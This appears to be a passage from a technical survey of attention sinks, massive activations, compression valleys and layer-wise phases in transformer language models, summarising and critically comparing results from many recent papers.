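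*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) combines the two explanations. In its mathematical model, training determines which positions gain or lose influence, while the residual stream gives recent tokens a separate route to the output. The paper suggests training models to distribute influence across positions in a chosen way, such as evenly, but it is theoretical and includes no experiments on trained models.

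Gradient influence also differs from retrieval accuracy. A model could copy a middle token correctly with only a small response to it. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between their profiles and retrieval failures to future work.

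## Why middle layers attend to the first token

Many heads put a very large weight on the attention sink, which is usually the first token, but this token adds little to their output. In the Llama and Qwen models discussed below, the conditions for this appear within the first fifth of the layers and last until close to the final layer.

### Sink scores and sink rates

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced a common way of counting sinks. A head's sink score is the average weight that it gives to the first token of a text with $T$ tokens:

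$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}A_{i1}$$

A head's score is the average attention weight that positions give the first token. For example, if four positions give it weights of 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the score is 0.85. The average includes the first token's weight on itself, but this adds only 0.016 with the 64 tokens that Gu and colleagues used. A head counts as a sink head if its score is above 0.3, and the sink rate is the share of a model's heads that are sink heads.

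| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

Most heads remain sink heads on random tokens, so sinks don't depend on meaningful text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B are sink heads by the same threshold.

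The sink rate doesn't measure how far a head's score is above the threshold, so a head with a score of 0.31 counts the same as one with 0.95. It also tends to fall as texts get longer. Some papers instead report the average share of attention on the first token, which is a different quantity even when the percentages are similar.

### From a massive activation to a sink

Sun and colleagues traced how sinks arise in seven Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The process starts with massive activations, values in the residual stream that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. One or two early feed-forward blocks write them into a few entries of the first token's vector.

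These blocks can produce such large values because they multiply two projections of their input together. For the affected entries, the output is roughly

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a direction of length 1 that triggers the effect, and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant for entry $k$. Normalised vectors all have about the same length, so the result depends on direction. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to $s$ produces 64 times as much output as one with a similarity of 0.1. The affected entries have nearly the same trigger direction, which is why they rise together and in almost fixed proportions.

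The residual stream then carries these values through the middle layers. Later blocks add to the same entries, but their additions are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

Before each attention block, normalisation turns the first token's vector into almost the same sparse vector in every text. Suppose the stream has four entries and the massive activations are in the first two:

| Residual stream | After RMSNorm |
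|---|---|
| (1000, 500, 1, −2) | (1.789, 0.894, 0.002, −0.004) |
| (1000, 500, −3, 1) | (1.789, 0.894, −0.005, 0.002) |

The last two entries, where the vectors differed, have almost disappeared. Doubling the first two entries would change very little.

Since a head computes its keys from the normalised vector, the first token's key is also nearly the same in every text. In a sink head, the queries of other tokens point closer to this key than to ordinary keys. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B the first token's keys are shorter than average, so the high scores come from their direction. For example, before scaling, a query of length 10 has a score of 24 with a key of length 3 at a cosine similarity of 0.8, but only 10 with a key of length 10 at a similarity of 0.1. In other heads, the queries don't line up with the first token's key, so no sink forms.

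One or more blocks near the end of the model cancel the massive activations by writing values of about the same size but opposite sign. The table converts Sun and colleagues' block numbers to layers.

| Model | Layers | Values enter | Relative depth | Values leave | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Layer 2 | 0.06 | Layer 31 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | Layers 4 and 5 | 0.14–0.18 | Layers 27 and 28 | 0.96–1.00 |
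| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | Layer 5 | 0.10 | Layers 45 to 48 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | Layer 7 | 0.19 | Layers 35 and 36 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | Layer 7 | 0.18 | Layer 40 | 1.00 |

In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block in layer 2 adds massive activations to the first token, and the one in layer 31 removes them, so the attention blocks in layers 3 to 31 all read a first token with massive activations. In Qwen3 8B, the feed-forward block in layer 7 adds the massive activations, and the ones in layers 35 and 36 remove them in two steps, so only the attention blocks in layers 8 to 35 read them in full.

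*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the activations in Qwen3-4B appear at layer 7 and that sinks start in the next layer. The paper argues that a single layer is responsible across model families. That fits most of the models in the table, but Qwen2.5 7B has two such layers.

### Why position matters more than the word

Sun and colleagues placed every token in the vocabularies of seven models in the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens produced massive activations there, and the lowest share in any of the models was 98.4%. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. Tokens that produced massive activations in the first position rarely did so in later positions.

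The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. This transformation turns the token's vector towards the trigger direction. Periods and line breaks can also become sinks, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves and so go through a similar transformation.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, describe the same difference in terms of averaging. Each later token receives an average of several value vectors, and this average varies less than the individual vectors do. If ten values are independent and have equal weights, the standard deviation of their average is 0.32 times that of a single value. The first token receives only its own value vector, so it stands out. In Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues measured a sharp fall in variation after the first position,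 then found a neuron in an early feed-forward block that responds strongly to the first token. Sun and colleagues identified the same block, if Li and colleagues number layers from 0.

To test this explanation, Li and colleagues blocked the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it. It became a sink, even though its word and position had not changed. Scaling up the difference between its attention output and the average value vector also produced a sink, but scaling up the whole output by the same factor did not. This is strong evidence that a token becomes a sink because its value vector isn't averaged with those of other tokens, and that being first matters mainly because the mask guarantees this.

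Results for repeated tokens also fit this explanation. When the input is one token repeated, attention in Llama and Mistral averages identical value vectors, so every copy ends up with the same vector as the first. Gu and colleagues showed that all the copies then have massive activations, which spreads the attention among them. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, so its copies are not identical. Gu and colleagues also trained models in which the first five tokens could all attend to each other, and sinks appeared among those tokens instead of only at the first.

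Models form attention sinks in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to a learned constant in the queries, the first feed-forward block's response to position information, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, moved or removed the sink. Gemma 7B begins with long vectors at every position. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), it makes the first token stand out by shrinking the other tokens' vectors, then lengthens them again in late layers.

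### Separating sinks from massive activations

Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. The table gives each model's largest activation and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). Their sink ratio uses the same 0.3 threshold and 64 tokens as the sink rate, but counts sinks anywhere in the first half of the text.

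| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (32 heads of dimension 128) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| **Normalisation** | | | |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra normalisation, with only queries and keys normalised before attention | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| **Head dimension** | | | |
| 32 heads of dimension 64 | 10.3 | 37.7% | 2,112 |
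| 32 heads of dimension 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| 32 heads of dimension 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| 512 heads of dimension 8 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| **Gates on attention's output** | | | |
| One per channel, depending on the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One per head, depending on the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One shared by all heads, depending on the current vector | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
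| One per head, with a fixed value | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| **Training positions** | | | |
| Loss counted only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The normalisation results show that sinks don't need massive activations. Normalising a block's output, which limits how much the block can add to the residual stream, cut the peak activation by 86% but left almost as many sinks. DynamicTanh compresses each entry separately instead of dividing the whole vector by its length, so one huge entry can't shrink the others to near zero. The model with DynamicTanh still used the first token as a sink, so it must have formed the sink through a different mechanism.

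Massive activations can also occur with few sinks. When Sun and colleagues counted the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell to 13%, but the peak activation became ten times larger.

Head dimension had a strong effect on sinks. Sun and colleagues suggest that larger heads have more room to separate the first token's key from the others. The sink ratio was still only 11% when they used 512 heads of dimension 8 to keep total attention capacity constant, so the effect of smaller heads does not seem to come just from reducing that capacity.

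A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies attention's output. Gates removed most of the sinks and massive activations, but only when each head had its own gate and that gate depended on the current vector. A single gate shared by all the heads almost eliminated massive activations but left 31% of the heads as sink heads.

The baseline sink ratio in these models is about half the 92% that Gu and colleagues measured in the finished Llama 2 7B, although the count is slightly more inclusive. Training on another 100 billion tokens raised the ratio to 63.3% and lowered the peak activation to 1,848. A model could also lose a specific ability without a noticeable change in perplexity.

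Evidence from a trained model also suggests that the attention sink and the abrupt jump in activations are partly separate. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) recorded the first layer in Qwen3 where at least half the heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. This was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for 40, while the jump in activations came at layer 6 for all 50. The 40 prompts fit Sun and colleagues' account, but in the other 10 the sink appeared before the jump.

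### What sinks do

One explanation is that attending to the first token lets a head do nothing. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to put its weight somewhere. If nearly all the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, the head's output is also close to zero. In 2019, Clark and colleagues suggested the same explanation for attention to BERT's separator tokens.

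Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special token that opens the text. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the opening token has the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and a small one otherwise.

Gu and colleagues also replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately and doesn't make them sum to 1. Models with up to a billion parameters then formed no sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports this with a proof that softmax models need sinks for tasks in which they should act only after a trigger.

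However, a high sink score doesn't always mean a head is idle. In models that process several kinds of media, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found heads with similarly high sink attention but opposite effects on performance. The sink's value vectors were short overall, but not equally small in every entry, so they could still carry some information. In vision transformers, *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) found one kind of sink that adds almost nothing and another that broadcasts shared information to many positions. Gating removed the first kind but substantially increased the number of the second.

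Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks also serve to limit how much tokens mix. Repeated attention can make token vectors too similar, as the proofs on rank collapse show. Weight on a sink with a small value vector leaves less weight for mixing the other tokens.

To test this idea, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the other positions' vectors. It spread much further when they removed the opening token, and the attention maps became smoother. This shows that the sink limits mixing in the trained model, but not that the model learned sinks for that reason. Removing a token that the model relied on throughout training may also disrupt the model in other ways.

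Their theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they report support for both. Sun and colleagues' experiments fit the second prediction less well. Raising the maximum training length from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the sink ratio only from 42.1% to 46.0%, while excluding early positions from the loss greatly reduced the ratio. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough for the prediction. But they measured the sink ratio on 64 tokens, and the models trained without early positions in the loss had never learned to predict tokens in texts that short. Those models might form more sinks on longer texts.

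A third explanation treats the sink as an implicit gate. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, start by assuming that the first token's value is zero. A head's output is then

$$\text{output}_i = (1-A_{i1})\sum_{j=2}^{i}\tilde A_{ij}\,v_jW_O, \qquad \tilde A_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}}{1-A_{i1}}$$

The weights $\tilde A_{ij}$ sum to 1 over the other tokens, so the factor $1-A_{i1}$ acts like a gate. If the first token gets a weight of 0.9, the head's output is a tenth of what it would be without the sink. The factor can differ between heads and positions, as an explicit gate can, and it depends on how well the other tokens match the query. If the exponentials of their scores add up to 7.4 and the first token's score is 4, the gate is 7.4 / (7.4 + 54.6), or 0.12. Adding another token with a score of 5 would raise it to 0.74.

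The gate explanation correctly predicts that sinks become unnecessary when each head has an explicit gate that depends on the current vector. This doesn't rule out the over-mixing explanation, because explicit gates can also limit mixing. The two explanations overlap considerably, because a head that does nothing has a nearly closed gate, and many such heads would slow mixing across the model.

### Editing a trained model or training a new one

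Two results from 2026 seem to conflict. Shi and colleagues concluded that moderately weakening sinks works better than eliminating them, because sinks are useful to the computation. Sun and colleagues found that models could lose most of their sinks with no increase in perplexity.

Shi and colleagues edited models that had already learned to use sinks. They zeroed some of the entries that normalisation amplifies most before attention, starting at the layer where massive activations appear. This raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average score on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9 without further training. Sun and colleagues instead trained new models, whose other weights could adapt to having few sinks from the start.

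This difference could explain the conflict, because when a sink is removed from a trained model, the softmax gives the lost weight to the other tokens, as with attention knockout. If a head gave 0.9 of its weight to the sink, its output becomes ten times as large, which later layers were not trained to handle.

Other experiments on trained models fit this explanation. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Xiao and colleagues dropped the earliest tokens from a model's memory during long texts. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude, but keeping just four initial tokens prevented this. Fu and colleagues set only the first token's value vector to zero, which leaves all the attention weights in that layer unchanged, and found a negligible loss. These results suggest that trained models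 depend much more on having somewhere to put spare attention than on what the first token's value contains.

A trained model can also depend on the first token without needing every head that attends to it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and proposes pruning the heads while keeping the token.

Fu and colleagues trained new models with ordinary attention, a separate sink parameter, or a gate for each head, and averaged the models' scores on ten benchmarks. Their results are consistent with Sun and colleagues' result.

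| Parameters | Ordinary attention | Sink parameter | Gate per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.5 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
| 1 billion | 42.6 | 43.3 | 42.7 |
| 2 billion | 45.5 | 46.4 | 46.3 |

The alternatives scored higher at every size, but by less than one point. At 0.6 billion parameters, the gated model had a slightly higher prediction error than the ordinary one.

The difference between editing a trained model and training a new one therefore explains most of the apparent conflict. But the new models with gates or sink parameters have another way to reduce a head's output, so their results don't show that models can do without reducing it. These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of training. A more direct test would remove the sinks from a trained model, add gates, and continue training to see whether the model recovered.

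### Models with gates or sink parameters

Several recent models include a built-in alternative to the first-token sink. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and DeepSeek-V4 add a learned number to the softmax denominator. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the formula as

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}+e^{z_h}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the attention score and $z_h$ is the sink parameter for head $h$. The weights on real tokens can now add up to less than 1, or even to nearly 0. In the "the red car" example, the exponentials at "car" added up to 4.086. A sink parameter of 3 would add 20.086 to the denominator, which would lower the total weight on the three tokens to 0.17 and the head's result from 1.97 to 0.33.

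This doesn't necessarily remove the first-token sink. Fu and colleagues saw no sink in their attention maps from gpt-oss, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that first-token sinks remain in gpt-oss 20B, particularly in its middle layers. The first token's share of attention rises and falls from one layer to the next, probably because the model alternates between full attention and attention to a local window. In a local layer, tokens far from the start can't attend to the first token. Yang and Song also found sinks in gpt-oss's full-attention layers. The findings may differ because of the choice of heads and layers, so an average over the whole model would be a poor summary.

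MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, got similar results with a sink parameter. According to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the parameter absorbed most of the spare attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. MiniMax left the parameter out of the final design, partly because it added complexity.

Fu and colleagues report that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4. How this attention changes across layers is harder to compare with an ordinary model, because each token in DeepSeek-V4 mostly attends to compressed entries, which each combine several tokens, and to a short window of recent tokens. Far into a text, the first token is available only as part of a compressed entry.

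Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses gates instead. Qiu and colleagues introduced this method in 2025, and Rizwan and colleagues summarise their results for a 15-billion-parameter model. Without gates, the first token received 46.7% of attention on average and 83% in one layer. Gates for each head lowered the average to 4.8% and the mean peak activation from about 1,053 to 94. A gate shared between heads also reduced the activations but left 30.1% of attention on the first token. Sun and colleagues' experiment with a shared gate had a similar result.

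The gated model also scored 58.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 without gates. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the gates' effect on sinks in models with about a million parameters, so results from very small models may not show what gates do in larger ones.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) compared attention's output before and after the gates in a Qwen model with a billion parameters. Before the gates, the strongest pattern across positions often followed the tokens that received the most attention. The gates weakened this pattern across the model's layers. In the version without gates, attention to the first token rose in the middle and late layers, so gating removes much of the usual difference between those layers and the first few.

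Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, goes further by replacing softmax attention in 69 of its 93 layers. These layers keep a running state of fixed size instead of dividing a total weight of 1 among earlier tokens. Only the other 24 layers, which have gates and are spread through the model, could form an ordinary attention sink. Rizwan and colleagues note that Kimi K3's developers published benchmark scores for texts of up to a million tokens but did not publish any measurements of sinks.

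## The claim that depth divides into mixing, compression and refinement

Attention sinks and massive activations appear in nearly the same layers, from the first fifth of a model until close to its end. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues build on this overlap a general three-phase account of what layers do at different depths, called Mix-Compress-Refine.

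| Phase | Relative depth | First token | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0–20% | No massive activations yet | Spread over many tokens |
| Compression | 20–85% | Massive activations | Mostly on the first token |
| Refinement | 85–100% | Closer in length to the other tokens | Sharp, often on the current or previous token |

The percentages are approximate, and in some models the mixing phase lasts for only one layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure mixing by averaging the row entropy of the attention maps. This score falls from about 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers. These numbers only make sense as fractions of the maximum entropy, because 0.7 nats would correspond to an even spread over just two tokens.

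The third phase begins gradually, as the other tokens' vectors grow longer from 40–60% of depth onward. The first token's vector starts out more than 1,000 times as long as theirs and is eventually less than 10 times as long. The sharp late attention also depends on the position encoding. Bloom 1.7B, the only model in the comparison without rotary encodings, returns to broad attention in its last layers. Even with rotary encodings, part of the late shift may reflect weaker sinks. When Oskin excluded sinks in Mistral-7B, the share of attention on nearby tokens hardly changed with depth.

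### Matrix-based entropy

The word "compression" here refers to a specific measurement. Suppose the rows of a matrix $X$ are the vectors of all the tokens in a text at one layer. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions such that the first captures as much of the rows' total squared length as possible, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Direction $j$ captures $\sigma_j^2$, which is a share $p_j$ of the total. The matrix-based entropy is

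$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

This entropy is 0 when all the vectors lie along one line, and $\log r$ when their squared length is spread evenly over $r$ directions. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reported that it dips in the middle layers of language models, a pattern now called a compression valley, and left the cause to future research.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a massive activation is enough to cause the dip. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ the total squared length of all the others, and $\alpha$ the fraction of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. Then

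$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The proof is short. $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest total squared length along any single direction. Along the first token's own direction the total is $M + \alpha R$, so the largest total can't be smaller than that. Dividing by $M + R$ gives a lower limit on the top direction's share and an upper limit on the entropy:

$$p_1 \ge p = \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}, \qquad H(X) \le p\log\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log\frac{r-1}{1-p}$$

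The upper limit is the entropy the matrix would have if everything outside the first token's direction were spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions.

For example, suppose the first token's vector has length 1,000 and 100 other vectors have length 10, all at right angles to the first. Then $M$ = 1,000,000, $R$ = 100 × 100 = 10,000 and $\alpha$ = 0. The top direction's share is at least 1,000,000 / 1,010,000, or 0.99, and the entropy is at most 0.010 + 0.091, or about 0.10 nats. The maximum entropy for 101 vectors is $\log 101$, or about 4.6 nats.

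In Pythia 410M, this upper limit nearly equals the measured entropy throughout the middle layers. There, the alignment term $\alpha R$ is small compared with $M$, so the length of one vector explains almost all of the valley.

### Correlations and the ablation in Llama 3 8B

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the first token's length, the entropy and the sink rate in six models, using about 7,500 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They correlated the changes in these measures from one layer to the next. Changes in the first token's length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy (standard deviation 0.18 across models) and 0.58 with changes in the next layer's sink rate (standard deviation 0.25).

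The first correlation is less informative than it looks. The entropy comes from a matrix that includes the first token's row, so the theorem nearly guarantees that the entropy falls when that row's norm becomes very large. The mathematics does not require the sink rate to change as well, and its correlation is weaker.

They also tested the connection in Llama 3 8B by ablating only what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token.

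| | Normal model | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the valley | 0.02 bits | 0.4–0.5 bits |
| Sink rate | 85–100% | 0% |
| First token's length compared with the others | At least 100 times | At most 2 times |

This is good evidence that the block's output at the first token produces both effects in this model. The ablation doesn't isolate the massive entries, because it also removes anything else the block writes there. A narrower experiment on Pythia 410M capped the largest entries at various values. Lower caps raised the entropy and, less regularly, reduced the sinks.

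Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, by contrast, build up their massive activations in several layers, and removing one stage restored only part of the entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also mention cases where sinks persisted after the compression had gone.

### Leaving out the first token

The theorem does not determine how the other tokens' vectors are arranged. In the worked example, the 100 shorter vectors could all be at right angles to one another or all lie along one line.

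| Arrangement of the 100 other vectors | Entropy with the first token | Entropy without it |
|---|---|---|
| At right angles to one another | 0.10 | 4.6 |
| Along one line | 0.06 | 0 |

The two cases look almost identical when the first token is included, but without it, one has no compression and the other is as compressed as possible. Low entropy in the middle layers is therefore very weak evidence that the model has compressed the text itself.

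The obvious test is to recompute the entropy without the first row, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't report this. In their ablation, keeping the first token's vector short in Llama 3 8B made the valley disappear, which suggests that the other vectors weren't producing one. However, the ablation also removed the sinks, so the other tokens may have mixed differently from usual.

Dropping only the first row might not be enough either. Kim and colleagues looked for sinks at other positions in a one-billion-parameter Qwen model and Pythia 410M, and selected about seven per text. Removing the patterns associated with these positions reduced the variance along the strongest direction by about 19% in both models.

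Another measure, intrinsic dimension, is much less sensitive to a single extreme vector. It estimates how many coordinates are needed to describe a set of points locally, usually from the distances between near neighbours, and one very distant point hardly affects those distances for the other points. It also measures something different from matrix-based entropy. Points evenly spaced around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle locates each point, but their matrix has two equally strong directions.

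Several studies found that intrinsic dimension peaks at the entropy valley or shortly before it. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) used all the tokens in a prompt and found that the dimension was highest in early-to-middle layers. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) reports a peak in intermediate layers that was absent in untrained models. Kowshik and Loftus (2024), in *Transformer Stages*, note that the dimensions in that study were of the order of 10, although the vectors had 4,096 entries. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in six smaller models the dimension peaked at about 19 to 22, then fell towards the last layer.

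Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found the opposite in Qwen3. They took the last position's vector at each step while the model solved maths problems, and the intrinsic dimension of these vectors fell in the middle layers. They also trained a probe to recognise patterns such as ABBA from sequences like "cat dog dog cat", then tested it on sequences with entirely different words. The probe transferred best in the middle layers, where the identity of the current word was harder to read.

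These studies' results differ partly because they describe different sets of points. Shuffling the words raised the peak when the points were tokens from one prompt, but random text greatly reduced it in the 2024 study. So the studies don't show that middle layers generally compress the content of a text. Zhang and colleagues' probe is better evidence that these layers discard some surface detail, and it doesn't rely on the first token.

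Models may not need a deep valley to predict well. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained models whose middle layers read and write only part of the residual stream. The narrowest layer, three-quarters of the way through the model, had 30% of the standard width. This design reduced the collapse of representations in the middle layers. At 2 billion parameters, the loss was 2.726, compared with 2.751 for an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. The result also fits the idea that middle layers need less room.

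### Whether one cause produces both effects

The claim that massive activations cause both compression and attention sinks combines a mathematical connection with a learned one. If one vector is long enough compared with the rest, the entropy must be low, so compression follows. Sinks form only if the model has learned queries that line up with the first token's key.

Sun and colleagues' training experiments showed that the second connection, between sinks and large activations, does not always hold. Some of their models kept nearly all their sinks with much smaller activations, while another had far fewer sinks and activations ten times as large. If the first token's vector was still much the longest in that last model, the theorem requires low entropy there, even though sinks were scarce. Measuring the entropy in such models would show whether low entropy and sinks can occur separately.

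Shi and colleagues argue that sinks form because the first token's vector settles into almost the same direction whatever the input, not because of the softmax. But the models that Gu and colleagues trained with sigmoid attention formed no sinks, so the softmax is at least part of the explanation.

The order of events also varies more than a single cause would suggest. In 10 of Yang and Song's 50 prompts, the sink appeared before the jump in activations. They also found that adding measures of the vectors' geometry, such as entropy, to the current attention scores improved predictions of whether a sink would soon form, raising average precision by 0.085. The vectors may therefore change before attention does, but this doesn't show that their change causes the sink.

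The evidence suggests that massive activations usually cause both attention sinks and compression in ordinary pre-norm models such as Llama 3 8B. It doesn't support the claim that sinks and compression must occur together.

### Which layers work best for classification and prediction

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also use the phases to explain why different tasks work best at different depths. They trained linear probes on each layer's vectors to answer multiple-choice questions and classify sentences by sentiment. Accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of depth. Performance peaked in the same range on 32 benchmark tasks for text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts for uses such as search and clustering. The middle layers scored 10–20% higher than the early and late ones.

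Next-token prediction needed the full depth. With the logit lens, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from more than 10,000 in early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed almost flat until 40–60% of depth and then rose sharply. The tuned lens gave a similar curve in the three models tested.

They suggest that compression helps classification by discarding irrelevant information. This doesn't follow from the overlap in depth, because the compression phase covers about two-thirds of the model, and classification performance could peak in the middle for many other reasons. The proposed mechanism also has a problem if the low entropy comes mostly from the first token, because the measured compression then hardly involves the vector of any other token a classifier might read.

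The timing doesn't fit closely either. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), the entropy was lowest at around 40–60% of depth, but texts with different meanings separated cleanly only in later layers, after the entropy had begun to rise. Before that, texts that merely shared words were harder to tell apart by their vectors.

### The first token's influence in late layers

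Mix-Compress-Refine predicts that the first token matters less near the model's final layers, as its vector stops standing out. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that its influence rose instead. They studied mistakes by Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, and traced the logit difference between the wrong token and a better one backwards through the model. At each layer, they divided the contribution at the last position into three parts: the first token, all other tokens, and a remainder they attribute to the position itself.

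The first token's contribution relative to the other two parts combined rose from about 0.15 in the early layers to about 0.27–0.36 in later ones. The other tokens' share was highest in the middle layers, at about 0.51, which seems inconsistent with the idea that those layers have stopped mixing, although the share was nearly as high in the late layers.

The conflict over late layers is only partial. Tan and colleagues' late group begins at layer 19, counting from 0, so about half of it falls in the compression phase. The first token's contribution usually changed most between layers 24 and 27, which are in the refinement phase, but they measured only the size of that change, not its direction. Their sample is also small and unusual, since it contains only 23 errors, all of which a simpler analysis of the input had failed to explain. Tan and colleagues also note that their method tends to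 give attention sinks disproportionately high scores.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Another way to divide the layers is to disturb them and observe the effect. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) did this with GPT-2 and Pythia models in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, using a million tokens of text. In one experiment they deleted a layer, so that the residual stream passed straight to the next one, and in the other they swapped two neighbouring layers.

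When layers were deleted or swapped, the models generally kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Disturbing the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers of Pythia. In the layers between, swapping did less damage than deletion. In an earlier test, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

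Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements, some of them on Microsoft's Phi models, and proposed four stages of inference:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | High sensitivity to deletion; more attention to the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up properties of the text | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction |
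| Prediction ensembling | Turns properties into candidate next tokens | From about halfway, more neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | More neurons that lower probabilities than raise them |

Robustness to deletion supports the idea that neighbouring layers make similar or independent additions to the stream. It doesn't show that a layer does nothing, since other layers may compensate. It also doesn't separate the second stage from the third, because both are robust. The evidence for that boundary comes from the neurons and the logit lens. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are fuzzy and that several stages can occur at once.

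Lad and colleagues describe attention in their first stage as local, which appears to contradict Mix-Compress-Refine, where early attention is broad. Attention sinks can explain much of the difference. In a 100-token text, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives 5% to the previous five tokens. A head that gives 90% to the first token and spreads the rest evenly gives those five only 0.5%. The head with broader attention therefore also counts as more local by Lad and colleagues' measure.

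### A change at mid-depth

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found one main change, about halfway through Llama 3.1 70B. Most of their measurements used ten maths problems. They first divided the length of each layer's addition to the residual stream by the length of the stream itself. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half and dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, then rose again in the last few layers.

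The direction of the additions changed at the same point. After the first few layers, most additions in the first half pointed partly against the existing stream and cancelled some of it. In the second half, they mostly pointed along the stream and strengthened it.

To see which later computations depended on a layer, Csordás and colleagues skipped that layer at every position up to a randomly chosen one and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half hardly affected later tokens, apart from a few layers near the very top. But when they skipped a layer at every position, including the one making the prediction, second-half layers mattered about as much as earlier ones. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token. Evidence from the logit lens is consistent with this, since its top five tokens began to match the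 model's final choices at about the same depth.

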